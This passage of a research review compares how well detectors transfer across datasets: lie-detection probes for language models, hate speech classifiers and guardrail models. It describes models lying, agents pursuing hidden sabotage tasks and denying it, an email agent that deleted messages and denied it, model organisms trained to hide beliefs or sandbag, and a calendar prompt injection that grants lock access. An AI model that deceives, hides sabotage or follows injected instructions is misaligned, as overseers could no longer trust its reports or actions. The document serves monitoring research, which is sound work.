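Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, contains a harder case. In one of its seven datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. An honest model would use the same words about a question it could not answer. On this dataset, the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 with Llama 3.3 70B, meaning it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained in the same way at the model's middle layer ranked the replies well, but still caught none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold. The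 choice of layer, which hardly mattered in Natarajan and colleagues' experiment, determined here whether the probe ranked the replies well.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid using any labeled lies. They had models play deceptive characters and honest ones, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as a lie-detecting direction. They expanded the published set of characters with some who pretend not to know things. On three of four models, this direction ranked lies across the benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset.

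On Llama, a probe trained on all the other datasets together did about as well, with an average AUROC of 0.915 against 0.917, excluding the hazardous questions. Training on pooled datasets transferred better here than it did for Hopkins and colleagues. However, AUROC only measures how well a probe ranks lies above honest answers. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms on each dataset's honest answers, none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

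When Al Zami and colleagues compared only lies and honest denials with identical wording, the role-play direction did no better on Llama than random directions can. It had mostly been detecting the words "I do not know". They derived a second direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third.

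Other research found a stronger common signal among lies that differed less. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on role-played lies also detected lies in a bluffing game, and a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The language test is easier than moving from factual lies to sandbagging, because translating a lie doesn't change what kind of lie it is.

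### One detector for every knowing falsehood

The best results for a single detector come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. Before building their probes, they narrowed the target to knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. The probes are not designed to detect deceptive intent or true statements that mislead.

Let C be everything in the transcript before the model's final reply. The reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement s and the model, given C, believes that s is false. Since nobody can look up a model's beliefs, Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

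1. The context clearly establishes the fact, for example in the output of a software tool.
2. The model gives one answer when asked neutrally and the opposite answer under a pressure that would be expected to change what it says.
3. The model's training required it to absorb the fact.

A falsehood is contextual if the transcript alone exposes it, and introspective otherwise. The email agent that deleted four hundred messages and denied it told a contextual falsehood, because the transcript shows the delete commands. If it had left the deletion out of its report, it would not have told a falsehood. Under this definition, a true statement counts as a knowing falsehood if the model wrongly believes it is false.

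The label on a contextual falsehood doesn't depend on which model is being tested, so the same dataset works for every model. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families and called the set FIBS, for "Falsehoods in Broad Settings". About three quarters of the transcripts are existing examples with a question added at the end, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply of yes or no. Either reply can follow an honest or a deceptive answer, and a yes is true only after an honest one, so neither the tone of the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label on its own. Other families contain lies from deception games, lies told under pressure, and false reports of what a software tool returned.

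The researchers included equal numbers of honest and deceptive rows, controlled for length and the number of messages, and capped each family at 8,000 rows. When a family contained lies that a model had generated, they added text from elsewhere so that a probe couldn't use the origin of the text as a cue. This is the remedy that worked for Kale and Vishwanath's injection probes, applied on a large scale. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The set is still artificial, and only 5.5% of its rows contain any reasoning.

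They trained four designs of probe on activations from six layers.

| Probe | What it reads | Parameters on Qwen3.5-397B | AUROC on held-out FIBS rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One word-piece; averages a separate linear probe per layer | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLP ensemble | The same, with a small neural network per layer | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| EFC | The last question and reply; uses averages and how activations vary together | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
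| Axial | The last question and reply; a small transformer that attends across words and layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

For the two ensembles, the last column shows the average of the separate layers' scores. A score of 0.925 is modest for familiar data, given that Natarajan and colleagues' linear probes reached 0.993 or more on most of their own test sources. The balancing may have removed easy cues, or a single direction may be too simple to capture 28 families of falsehood.

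The main tests gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task as well. A probe for falsehoods can't assess an action directly, so after each step the researchers appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and two possible replies, "Yes." and "No." After sabotage of any kind, "No." would be false. The probe scored the transcript once with each reply, and the researchers used the difference between the scores as the measure of suspicion.

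Probes on Qwen3.5-397B reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, two collections of sabotage tests. The best monitors that read the agents' messages and actions, but not their reasoning, scored 97.7% and 97.6%. The difference was larger at low false-positive rates. At a 1% rate on SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 73% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onward, while the same language model caught 30% when prompted to review its own transcript.

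The agent had read the secret instructions and the text monitors had not, but the probe must have detected more than those instructions in the agent's activations. About a third of the harmless steps came from runs with secret instructions, before the agent had begun to act on them. A probe that detected only the instructions would score those steps the same as the sabotage, and its AUROC would be about 0.83. Still, nobody knows how much the instructions helped the probe, and misbehavior in real use may not begin with an explicit order.

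More training data kept improving the probes. When the training set grew from 39,000 rows to the full 152,980, AUROC rose for all four probe designs on all three of the largest models, and the gain was clearly above zero in 9 of the 12 cases. Most of these gains were 0.01 or less, but one probe on Kimi K3 gained 0.175.

More variety at a fixed number of rows helped much less. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained 640 probes on different numbers of families. At 39,000 rows, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. The clearest benefits came at 6,000 rows, from using several families instead of one. This agrees with Hopkins and colleagues' finding that mixing in more types of lie didn't improve transfer.

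The recall figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test data. The best design varied by model. EFC caught the most on Qwen3.5-397B, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the simple linear ensemble caught 46% and EFC caught 29%.

The question also had to suit the benchmark. BashArena's episodes are long, and its honest tasks often require changes that resemble sabotage, so a general question produced too many false alarms. The researchers instead asked, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", which raised AUROC by up to 0.12. That wording relies on knowing that the benchmark assigns hidden side tasks, so a company that doesn't know what form misbehavior will take would have to use the general question. On BashArena, the EFC and axial probes on Kimi K3 scored at least 0.97 with every wording, while the two simpler designs on the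 same model scored between 0.73 and 0.85.

### Does the model believe what it denies?

A lie detector meant to find hidden goals needs to be tested on models that have them. Researchers usually make these models, called model organisms, by fine-tuning a model to behave in a certain way and deny doing so. But a model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically. The test would then count a detector as wrong for correctly calling the claim honest. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

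Prompted lies have label problems too. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the part of Liars' Bench in which models give wrong answers to hazardous questions. The checking model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the samples labeled as lies and in 13% of those labeled honest. A response labeled as a lie isn't one if the tested model gave the answer it believed was right.

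Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new organisms that write out a hidden belief in their chain of thought and deny it in their replies. One believes that its user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it writes in its chain of thought that the user is female and chooses feminine endings, but when asked directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. On new questions where gender mattered only implicitly, organisms of this kind acted on the belief 78% of the time with the newer of two base models and 60% with the older.

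The researchers then compared detectors on prompted lies and on these models trained to lie. Besides Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, they tested a new one, called Did-You-Lie, which reads the model's activations as it answers whether it lied. For a third detector, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
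|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the loss comes from the thresholds. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked lies above honest answers three times in four, but its yes-or-no classifications were close to guessing. A language model that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that the chain of thought revealed, which gave that model an advantage.

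To test whether the fine-tuning or the kind of lie was causing the probes to fail, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hold and hide the belief about gender, without fine-tuning it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe again performed at chance, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the lie comes from fine-tuning or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy.

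Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their axial probe on seven of these organisms. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. They also trained an eighth organism to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. It denies this goal to everyone, so the same denial is a lie when told to business customers and true when told to free users. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users, so it responds to something besides the wording.

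Results on the other organisms were less clear. The probe scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that concealed a belief about gender, and 0.63 on one that secretly underperformed at mathematics. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe, which was trained on 163,016 examples, caught a median of 40% of the lies across all eight organisms. Asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers takes very little compute and caught 39%, so the probe's training added little on these tests.

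### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect transfer.

| | Natarajan and colleagues | Hopkins and colleagues | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 200 facts under two instructions | About 5,000 transcripts | Prompted lies about cities | 152,980 transcripts |
| Target | Intention to deceive | Replies that conflict with the evidence | Statements the model believes false | The same, mostly provable from the transcript |
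| Detector | Linear probe, one layer | Fine-tuned language model | Did-You-Lie probe, one layer | Probes on six layers |
| Main model | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 27B | Qwen3.5-397B |
| Test | Ten deception datasets | Unseen categories of lie | Trained liars | Sabotage by agents |
| AUROC | 0.72 for one probe, 0.80 for the best match | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The amount of training data probably explains some of the difference. Hopkins and colleagues trained on about as many rows as the smaller samples in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment, and with samples that small, results still varied widely depending on which rows were chosen. But on Qwen3.5-397B, the last 114,000 rows added at most 0.01 to any probe's AUROC, so the amount of data alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.75 and 0.98.

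How well a detector works depends on the model being tested, and not only on its size. At a 1% false-positive rate, the EFC probe caught 14% of sabotage on the smallest Qwen3.5 model and about 75% on the 27-billion-parameter one. Gemma 3 27B is the same size as the latter, but it scores 10 on the capability index that Cooney and colleagues use, against 42 for Qwen3.5-27B. Across their 31 models, every detector of prompted lies did better on more capable models. A weak model may not clearly represent that it is saying something false, which would leave little for any detector to find. This could explain much of the poor results on Gemma, but no one has run Hopkins and colleagues' experiment on a stronger model where detection still has room to improve.

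Researchers have partly isolated only one difference, the type of detector. On Cooney and colleagues' organisms, single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, while the axial probe reached 0.94. Probe design therefore accounts for at least half of the axial probe's advantage over Did-You-Lie when the comparison uses a middling layer, and slightly less when it uses the best layer. The rest could come from the training data, the honest answers used for comparison, or the way the probes read the reply. Hollinsworth and colleagues have not separated these. Design matters less for sabotage, where the four designs were within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models.

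The two remaining differences, the definition of a lie and the test, are hard to separate. Hopkins and colleagues counted sycophancy and unfaithful explanations as lies, although a model may believe what it says in both. FIBS excludes such cases. Most FIBS examples end with a question about the model's own conduct, so the sabotage tests presented a familiar form of falsehood about unfamiliar behavior, whereas Hopkins and colleagues changed the form as well. The two findings are compatible if probes transfer well between topics and situations but poorly between kinds of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues' weaker results on hidden goals also suggest this pattern. Their experiment with fewer families doesn't settle the question, because they dropped families at random and never held out a whole kind of falsehood.

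None of the four studies compares the two designs directly. A direct comparison would require training one probe on all of FIBS and specialist probes on each of its families, then testing both designs at the same false-positive rate on a kind of lie that neither was trained on.

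## What happens when hate speech classifiers are moved between datasets or merged?

Researchers who build classifiers for hateful and abusive posts have tested them on one another's datasets since at least 2018, so content moderation has the longest record of such tests. Most of the work before 2025 used small language models or plain word counts, so its scores are out of date, but its experiments on why classifiers fail are still useful.

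These studies mostly report F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. Macro-F1 computes F1 separately for the hateful and the harmless posts and averages the two, so a classifier can't score well by ignoring the rarer class. If 10% of posts are hateful, a classifier that calls every post harmless has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of 47.

### Scores on unfamiliar datasets, 2018 to 2022

In *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, Karan and Šnajder (2018) trained a simple word-count classifier on each of nine English datasets and tested each classifier on all nine. F1 often fell by more than half on datasets the classifier hadn't been trained on. Having more training data didn't make up for a difference in source. A classifier trained on about 1,200 Fox News comments had an F1 of 49 on other Fox News comments, while one trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments had an F1 of 13 on them.

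More complex models had the same problem. According to Yin and Zubiaga, Gröndahl and colleagues found in 2018 that neural networks lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 when moved between Twitter datasets. Arango and colleagues later found that two classifiers with leading scores on Waseem and Hovy's tweets dropped by around 30 points on HatEval. The original scores had been too high because one classifier's developers had extracted features from the training and test posts together, and the other's had duplicated rare examples before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up in both sets. BERT, a small language model from Google that became the standard tool, lost between 2 and 30 points across four datasets.

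Much of the trouble with moving classifiers between datasets comes from how researchers collect posts. Hateful and offensive posts make up less than about 3% of social media, so a random sample would contain very few. Researchers instead search for slurs and hashtags or follow known offenders, and each search produces different patterns in the data. When two datasets had been built with similar search terms, a classifier trained on either one worked well on the other.

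A classifier can do well on Waseem and Hovy's dataset by recognizing the writing of two users, because they wrote 65% of its hateful tweets and both have tweets in the training and test sets. The words most strongly associated with hate in the dataset include "football" and "announcer", because many of the tweets are about women in sports.

Researchers disagree about whether the share of abusive posts in a dataset affects how well classifiers transfer. Yin and Zubiaga cite one study in which datasets with more abuse transferred better, and another in which the two datasets that transferred best had the least abuse. The second study attributed their performance to explicit abuse and less selective sampling. Differing definitions of hate speech also lower the scores, and few of these experiments separate that effect from the other causes.

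Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, isolated one cause of poor transfer, the group being targeted. For each of ten groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people, they drew equal numbers of hateful posts from the same four datasets, so that a post's source would not indicate its target. F1 still often fell from over 70 to under 40 when a classifier trained on hate against one group was tested on hate against another. Classifiers for groups in the same category, such as religion or gender, behaved most alike. A classifier trained on posts about one group is therefore a narrow detector, even if its developers call it a hate speech classifier.

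### Why a Wikipedia classifier missed sexist tweets

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, examined the effect of topic more closely. They trained BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia discussion-page comments that annotators had labeled toxic or normal, and tested it on tweets. The abusive, hateful and normal tweets came from Founta and colleagues' dataset, and the racist and sexist ones from Waseem and Hovy's.

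| Tweets | Classified correctly | After removing harmless comments about Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% |
| Normal | 96% | 97% |

Macro-F1 over all the tweets was about 90 despite the failure on racism and sexism, because those tweets made up only 14% of the offensive ones. Even the good results would be hard to use at scale. If 10,000 of a million tweets were abusive, the original classifier would catch 9,400 of them and raise about 39,600 false alarms.

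To find out what the classifier had learned from, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko ran a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. The model produced 20 topics. Eleven, with 54% of the comments, were about running Wikipedia, including edits, sources and deletions. Two were general conversation, and the other seven contained profanity or mentioned groups that are often targets of abuse.

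In the most profane topic, annotators had labeled 97% of the comments toxic. The classifier caught practically every offensive tweet in this topic, including the sexist and racist ones, but it also flagged 74% of the few normal tweets there. It had evidently learned to rely heavily on swearing, which is common in Founta's abusive class. Under Waseem and Hovy's rules, however, a tweet that unfairly criticizes women can count as sexist even if it contains no swear words. None of the coherent Wikipedia topics was strongly associated with sexism or racism, so the classifier had seen few examples of either.

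The broad topic of a tweet explains much less. Among tweets on general topics, the classifier recognized 94% of the abusive ones and only 29% of the sexist ones. Most of the gap must therefore come from finer differences, such as how openly a tweet insults someone, and from how the labels were defined. Wikipedia's annotators were looking for comments likely to make people leave a discussion, which is not the same as looking for sexism.

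Pruning the training data by topic helped a little. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed the harmless comments about running Wikipedia, results improved by one to five points in every class, as the last column shows. Changing the ratio of toxic to normal comments had only traded missed abuse against false alarms, and tripling the number of comments at a fixed ratio had changed nothing. They could remove all the comments on these topics, more than half of the dataset, without lowering the score on Wikipedia itself. But pruning can't add the missing examples of sexism, so a builder needs other datasets for those.

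### Merging datasets under one label

*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) merged 13 datasets into 83,230 tweets labeled "hate" or "not hate". This required deciding which of the original labels counted as hate. Sexism did, for example, but in one dataset offensive language counted only if it was aimed at a group.

They then fine-tuned four small language models in three ways: on all the merged training data, on the single dataset that gave the best average, and on a mixed sample no larger than that single dataset. The table gives the average macro-F1 over 12 test sets.

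| Model | All merged data (58,213 tweets) | Mixed sample | Best single dataset | Size of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeLMs | 70.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | About 1,150 |
| BERTweet | 70.1 | 68.6 | 58.3 | About 5,290 |
| RoBERTa | 69.7 | 62.8 | 60.1 | About 1,150 |
| BERT | 67.9 | 61.4 | 57.2 | About 2,100 |

Training on a mix of datasets raised scores by 3 to 10 points compared with training on the same amount of data from a single dataset. Some of that gain may be due to class balance, since the mixed samples contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets and the single datasets did not. Using all the data added another 2 to 7 points. The largest gain was on a dataset about prejudice against East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the best single-dataset models scored between 10 and 20 and the models trained on merged data scored between 49 and 68.

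Models trained on a single dataset usually did better on that dataset than models trained on the merged data, a difference the averages don't show. BERT trained only on tweets about the 2020 US election scored 73.5 on other tweets from that dataset, while BERT trained on all the datasets scored 60.5. On a sexism dataset, BERTweet scored 87 when trained on that dataset alone and 82 when trained on the merged data. On two other datasets, the difference was two points or less.

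All 12 test sets came from datasets in the merged training data, so the merged models had trained on data from the same source as every test set, while each single-dataset model had done so for only one. Antypas and Camacho-Collados also collected a small independent test set, on which all four models scored higher when trained on the mixed samples than on the full merged data (78.3 against 56.2 for RoBERTa). The test set contains only 20 hateful tweets, labeled by one person, so the result is weak evidence that a small balanced sample generalizes better than a large unbalanced one.

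A stricter test leaves the target dataset out of training. Yuan and Rizoiu (2022) did this with nine datasets in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*. They trained a shared BERT with a separate output for each dataset, so each could keep its own categories. To classify posts from the left-out dataset, they either took a majority vote of the outputs or trained a new output on merged binary labels. One of these two methods gave the best result on seven of the nine datasets, ahead of every classifier trained on a single dataset.

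The main exception was again Waseem and Hovy's dataset, where the new output scored 38. That is slightly worse than the 40 from calling every tweet harmless, and a classifier trained only on public figures' tweets scored 60. Even where the shared model scored best, adding training examples from the target dataset improved it, from 64 to 75 on HatEval. Yuan and Rizoiu did not test a plain merger with a single output, so their results show that using several datasets helps, but not whether separate outputs help.

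### One model that keeps every dataset's labels

Larger models have raised the scores since then. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), they transferred better between datasets of veiled hate speech. But probes may transfer less well than fine-tuned models. In the same experiments, training only a linear classifier on top of the largest model, instead of fine-tuning the model, lowered scores by less than 2 points on familiar datasets but by up to 7 on new ones.

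Edman, Dementieva and Fraser made the most direct comparison of specialists with a generalist in *From Specialization to Generalization* (August 2026). They combined 36 English datasets, with 61 subtasks and about 650,000 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on all of them to produce HIPPO. They kept each dataset's own labels, whereas Antypas and Camacho-Collados converted labels to a common scheme. Each example pairs a text with a question specific to its dataset, such as whether the text should be classified as hateful, or which of four listed kinds of sexism it contains. Some tasks require the model to write text, such as a politer version of a toxic comment.

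For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model separately on each of nine datasets, which together provide 17 test tasks. They also looked up the best published result for each task and prompted GPT-5 mini, a small general model from OpenAI, without training it. Five of the 17 tasks involve only deciding whether a post is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynous. These come closest to what a monitor does, so the last column shows their average.

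| System | Average, all 17 tasks | Tasks on which HIPPO scored higher | Average, five yes-or-no tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPPO | 70.3 | | 78.2 |
| Same model, trained on each dataset separately | 68.0 | 14 | 77.0 |
| Best published result for each task | 68.5 | 7 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 55.3 | 14 | 74.6 |

HIPPO did worse than the separately trained models on three tasks. It scored 83.7 against 85.0 at detecting sexism in the EDOS dataset, 76.7 against 79.0 at detecting hateful or offensive posts in HASOC, and 64.8 against 65.2 at rewriting toxic comments. Three of its 14 wins were by half a point or less. Two thirds of its total advantage came from four tasks about misogyny and sexism in the AMI and EDOS datasets.

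Edman and colleagues have a plausible explanation for two of those four, one from each dataset. AMI's "discredit" category means nearly the same thing as EDOS's "derogation", and AMI's "dominance" means nearly the same thing as EDOS's "animosity". A model trained on both datasets therefore gets two sets of examples of the same distinction, which seems to be why merging helped on these two tasks. HIPPO confused the categories less often than the specialists did. On the five yes-or-no tasks, HIPPO led by only 1.2 points, winning three and losing two.

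The published specialists beat HIPPO on 10 of the 17 tasks, and HIPPO's higher average comes from large margins on a few others. Several of the specialists were ensembles, which combine the answers of multiple models, and some were far larger than HIPPO. A 32-billion-parameter version of HIPPO averaged 71.7 and beat the published results on 11 tasks. A 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 29.4, partly because it often failed to answer in the requested format.

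GPT-5 mini's low average is mostly due to the detailed tasks. The prompts for these named categories such as "animosity" without defining them, so the model had to infer how a particular group of annotators used the terms. On the yes-or-no tasks it scored within 2.4 points of the specialists, and on HatEval's main task it scored 10 points higher than HIPPO.

### Datasets and languages absent from training

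Edman and colleagues also trained nine more versions of HIPPO, each without one of the nine test datasets. The table compares them with the full HIPPO and with the original model before any training on hate speech. The rows for subsets are averages of the published scores for each task.

| Tasks | Untrained | Trained without the test dataset | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
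| Five yes-or-no tasks | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| 11 with a similar task elsewhere in the training data | 56.0 | 63.7 | 70.2 |
| Six with no similar task, or only a partly similar one | 40.0 | 43.2 | 70.3 |

Training on the other datasets raised scores by an average of 6 points, and including the test dataset in training raised them by another 14. The size of the second gain depended mostly on whether another dataset covered a similar question. When one did, leaving out the test dataset lowered scores by 7 points. When none fully did, leaving it out lowered scores by 27 points, and the trained model scored only 3 points higher than the untrained one.

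On three tasks, HIPPO beat the specialist without training on the specialist's dataset. One was misogyny detection in AMI, where HIPPO scored 78.4 and the specialist 74.8. But on six tasks, training on the other datasets made the model worse than no training. In three of the six, the model had to decide whether a post was targeted. In HatEval, "targeted" means aimed at an individual, and about half of the training examples are targeted. In HASOC, posts aimed at a group also count, and 85% of the training examples are targeted. A model that learned HASOC's definition would therefore wrongly label HatEval posts aimed at groups as targeted.

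In languages other than English, the full HIPPO did worse than the untrained model at classifying posts and on the multilingual versions of HateCheck, but better at rewriting toxic comments. Its HateCheck results were poorest in Arabic and Hindi and on slurs. It identified harmless sentences almost perfectly in every language, so most of its errors were missed hate speech. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset did about as well as the untrained model on classification and generally better on HateCheck. Long training in English seems to have reduced the model's knowledge of other languages.

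*PersonaHate* (November 2026) still lists poor transfer as a common failure of hate speech detectors. It proposes training on synthetic posts that a language model writes in the voices of different personas. One small model trained this way scored 70.9 on HateXplain and 89.8 on another benchmark. Both scores are respectable for unfamiliar data, but the 19-point gap shows that performance still depends heavily on the test set.

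### Did keeping the label names make the difference?

A detector can satisfy two conflicting definitions only if it knows which one applies, so there is good reason to expect this information to matter. The question given to HIPPO hints at the definition, so HIPPO can answer yes when the question for one dataset is whether a post is offensive and no when the question for another is whether the same post is hateful.

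The protection is incomplete because several of the 36 datasets include a question about whether a post is "hateful", but the word's meaning differs between them. Edman and colleagues left definitions out of the questions, partly because many datasets don't provide any and partly because they worried that a definition repeated word for word would let the model identify the dataset. A list of categories that occurs in only one dataset could have the same effect. HIPPO may then behave partly like a set of specialists that share one network, which would fit its excellent scores on familiar questions and its poor scores on new ones.

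Edman and colleagues' experiment can't separate the effect of the label names from the effect of more data. HIPPO was trained on about 650,000 examples, while the specialists had between 4,000 and 160,000 each. The gains were largest on AMI, the smallest dataset, and only half a point on Jigsaw, the largest, as one would expect if quantity mattered. HASOC doesn't fit this pattern, since it is the second smallest dataset and gained nothing on average. To isolate the effect of the label names, someone would have to train the same model on the same examples with the labels reduced to "harmful" and "harmless", then compare the two versions on the yes-or-no tasks. A second control would cut the mixed training set to the size of each specialist's, as Antypas and Camacho-Collados did.

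Older experiments on smaller models come closer to isolating the effect. Magnossão de Paula, Rosso and Spina (2023), in *Mitigating Negative Transfer with Task Awareness*, trained a shared model on sexism, hate speech and toxic language, with a separate output for each. In one version, they added a short description of the task to the text, such as "Sexism detection", so that the shared part of the model received this information too. This improved the results even though the data and outputs stayed the same. Karan and Šnajder got a similar benefit in 2018 by letting a classifier learn one general weight for each word and an extra weight for each dataset. The general weight suits a word like "moron", which is abusive almost anywhere, and the extra weights suit a word like "fruit", which is an insult only in some places. Their classifier for racist and sexist tweets improved from 68 to 73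 when they used this method to add a dataset about aggression.

In both experiments, the builder knew which dataset each test post came from. But a company that screens posts under its own policy may have a question that doesn't match any of the 61 that HIPPO has learned. It can use the closest one, but Edman and colleagues' results suggest that it will then lose perhaps 7 points if the match is good and far more if it is poor.

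## Do specialist guardrail models beat a single one?

Hate speech classifiers detect roughly one kind of harm, but a guardrail model may also have to detect malware, suicide risk, copyright violations and agents that exceed their permissions. Mo and colleagues argue that one model handles this mixture badly because each threat needs its own decision boundary, the line a classifier draws between harmful and harmless cases. For example, detecting hate speech involves considering a sentence's tone and target, but whether a deletion is misconduct depends on what the user authorized. If one model learns both rules with the same parameters, training on one may make it worse at the other. Mo and colleagues call this task interference.

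The effects of interference should shrink as the single model grows, because the labels are consistent and a large enough model could in principle learn them all. A larger model can't resolve a mismatch in how the labels are defined.

### How RouteGuard works

Mo and colleagues' remedy, RouteGuard, divides the 15 categories of harm in their GuardZoo dataset among five specialists.

| Specialist | Categories |
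|---|---|
| Agent | Agent safety |
| Cyber | Cyberattacks; copyright violations; sensitive information about organizations and governments |
| Harm | Physical harm, weapons and drugs; self-harm; mental health crises; animal abuse; child abuse |
| Non-violent | Non-violent unethical behavior |
| Social | Hate speech and harassment; controversial politics; misinformation; sexual content |

Each specialist is a copy of Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a guardrail model with 0.6 billion parameters. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned it to list violations in its own domain, and to answer "none" both for safe conversations and for those that break only another specialist's rules. The router is a further Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The system works in four steps:

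1. The router reads the conversation and writes a list of domains, such as "agent, cyber", or an empty list if it finds nothing wrong.
2. If the list is empty, the system returns "safe" and runs no specialist.
3. Otherwise, each specialist on the list reads the conversation independently and reports the violations it finds.
4. The system returns every violation that any specialist reported. If they all answer "none", the verdict is "safe".

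In the R-Judge smart lock case, an instruction planted in a calendar leads an agent to give Amy access to the user's lock. GuardZoo gives this transcript three labels: agent safety, because the agent treated untrusted text as an order; cyberattack, because it opened a lock to an outsider; and non-violent unethical behavior, because it changed permissions without the user's consent. The router should therefore list all three domains, and each of the three specialists should report one violation. If the router left out "cyber", the system would still return "unsafe", but the security team might never receive the alert. If the router returned an empty list, no specialist would see the transcript.

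### RouteGuard against single models

For comparison, Mo and colleagues fine-tuned single guardrail models on the same data, with all 15 categories. They set aside two whole sources, ToxicChat and a moderation dataset from OpenAI, and split the other seven into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They measured how accurately each system told safe conversations from unsafe ones, and how well it named the violations in the unsafe ones. They scored the naming with macro F1, which gives each category equal weight, and micro F1, which pools all the category decisions, so common categories count for more.

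The table shows the results on familiar sources, in order of total size.

| System | Total parameters | Safe/unsafe accuracy | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 87.4 | 62.7 | 69.8 |
| RouteGuard, smallest router | 3.6 billion | 86.3 | 67.8 | 70.6 |
| Single Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 89.2 | 69.9 | 71.3 |
| RouteGuard, middle router | 7 billion | 89.2 | 70.2 | 71.9 |
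| Single Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 89.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| RouteGuard, largest router | 11 billion | 89.2 | 71.0 | 72.2 |

The largest RouteGuard had a macro F1 of 70.99, against 70.54 for the best single model. It classified about ten more conversations correctly out of roughly 5,200. Size alone could explain gains this small. The smallest RouteGuard is nearly as large as the 4-billion-parameter single model but did worse on all three measures, and the middle one roughly tied with the 8-billion-parameter single model.

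On the two held-out sources, the differences are larger.

| System | Safe/unsafe accuracy | F1 for "unsafe" | Micro F1 for categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 81.5 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| Single ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 83.9 | 65.6 | 44.3 |
| Single LlamaGuard 3, 8 billion | 84.8 | 66.1 | 46.4 |
| The five specialists with the best conventional router | 83.9 | 54.1 | 38.8 |
| RouteGuard, largest router | 87.1 | 66.3 | 53.0 |

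RouteGuard identifies the type of harm better than any of the single models, but it isn't clearly better at detecting harm. Its accuracy is higher than LlamaGuard 3's, but its F1 for "unsafe" is almost the same, which is possible only if RouteGuard caught fewer unsafe conversations. These scores imply that LlamaGuard 3 caught about 14.9 unsafe conversations per 100 test conversations and RouteGuard about 12.7, while LlamaGuard 3 raised about 4.5 more false alarms per 100. Because the two systems had different false-positive rates, these figures don't show which is the better detector.

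The base model also mattered more than the design. LlamaGuard 3 and Qwen3Guard, both single models with 8 billion parameters and the same training data, were 23 points apart on categories. RouteGuard led LlamaGuard 3 by less than 7 points.

### Interference, size or routing?

The most direct evidence for interference comes from testing each specialist on its own domain, without the router. The table gives macro F1 over the categories in each domain.

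| Domain | Specialist, 0.6 billion | Single model, 0.6 billion | Single model, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
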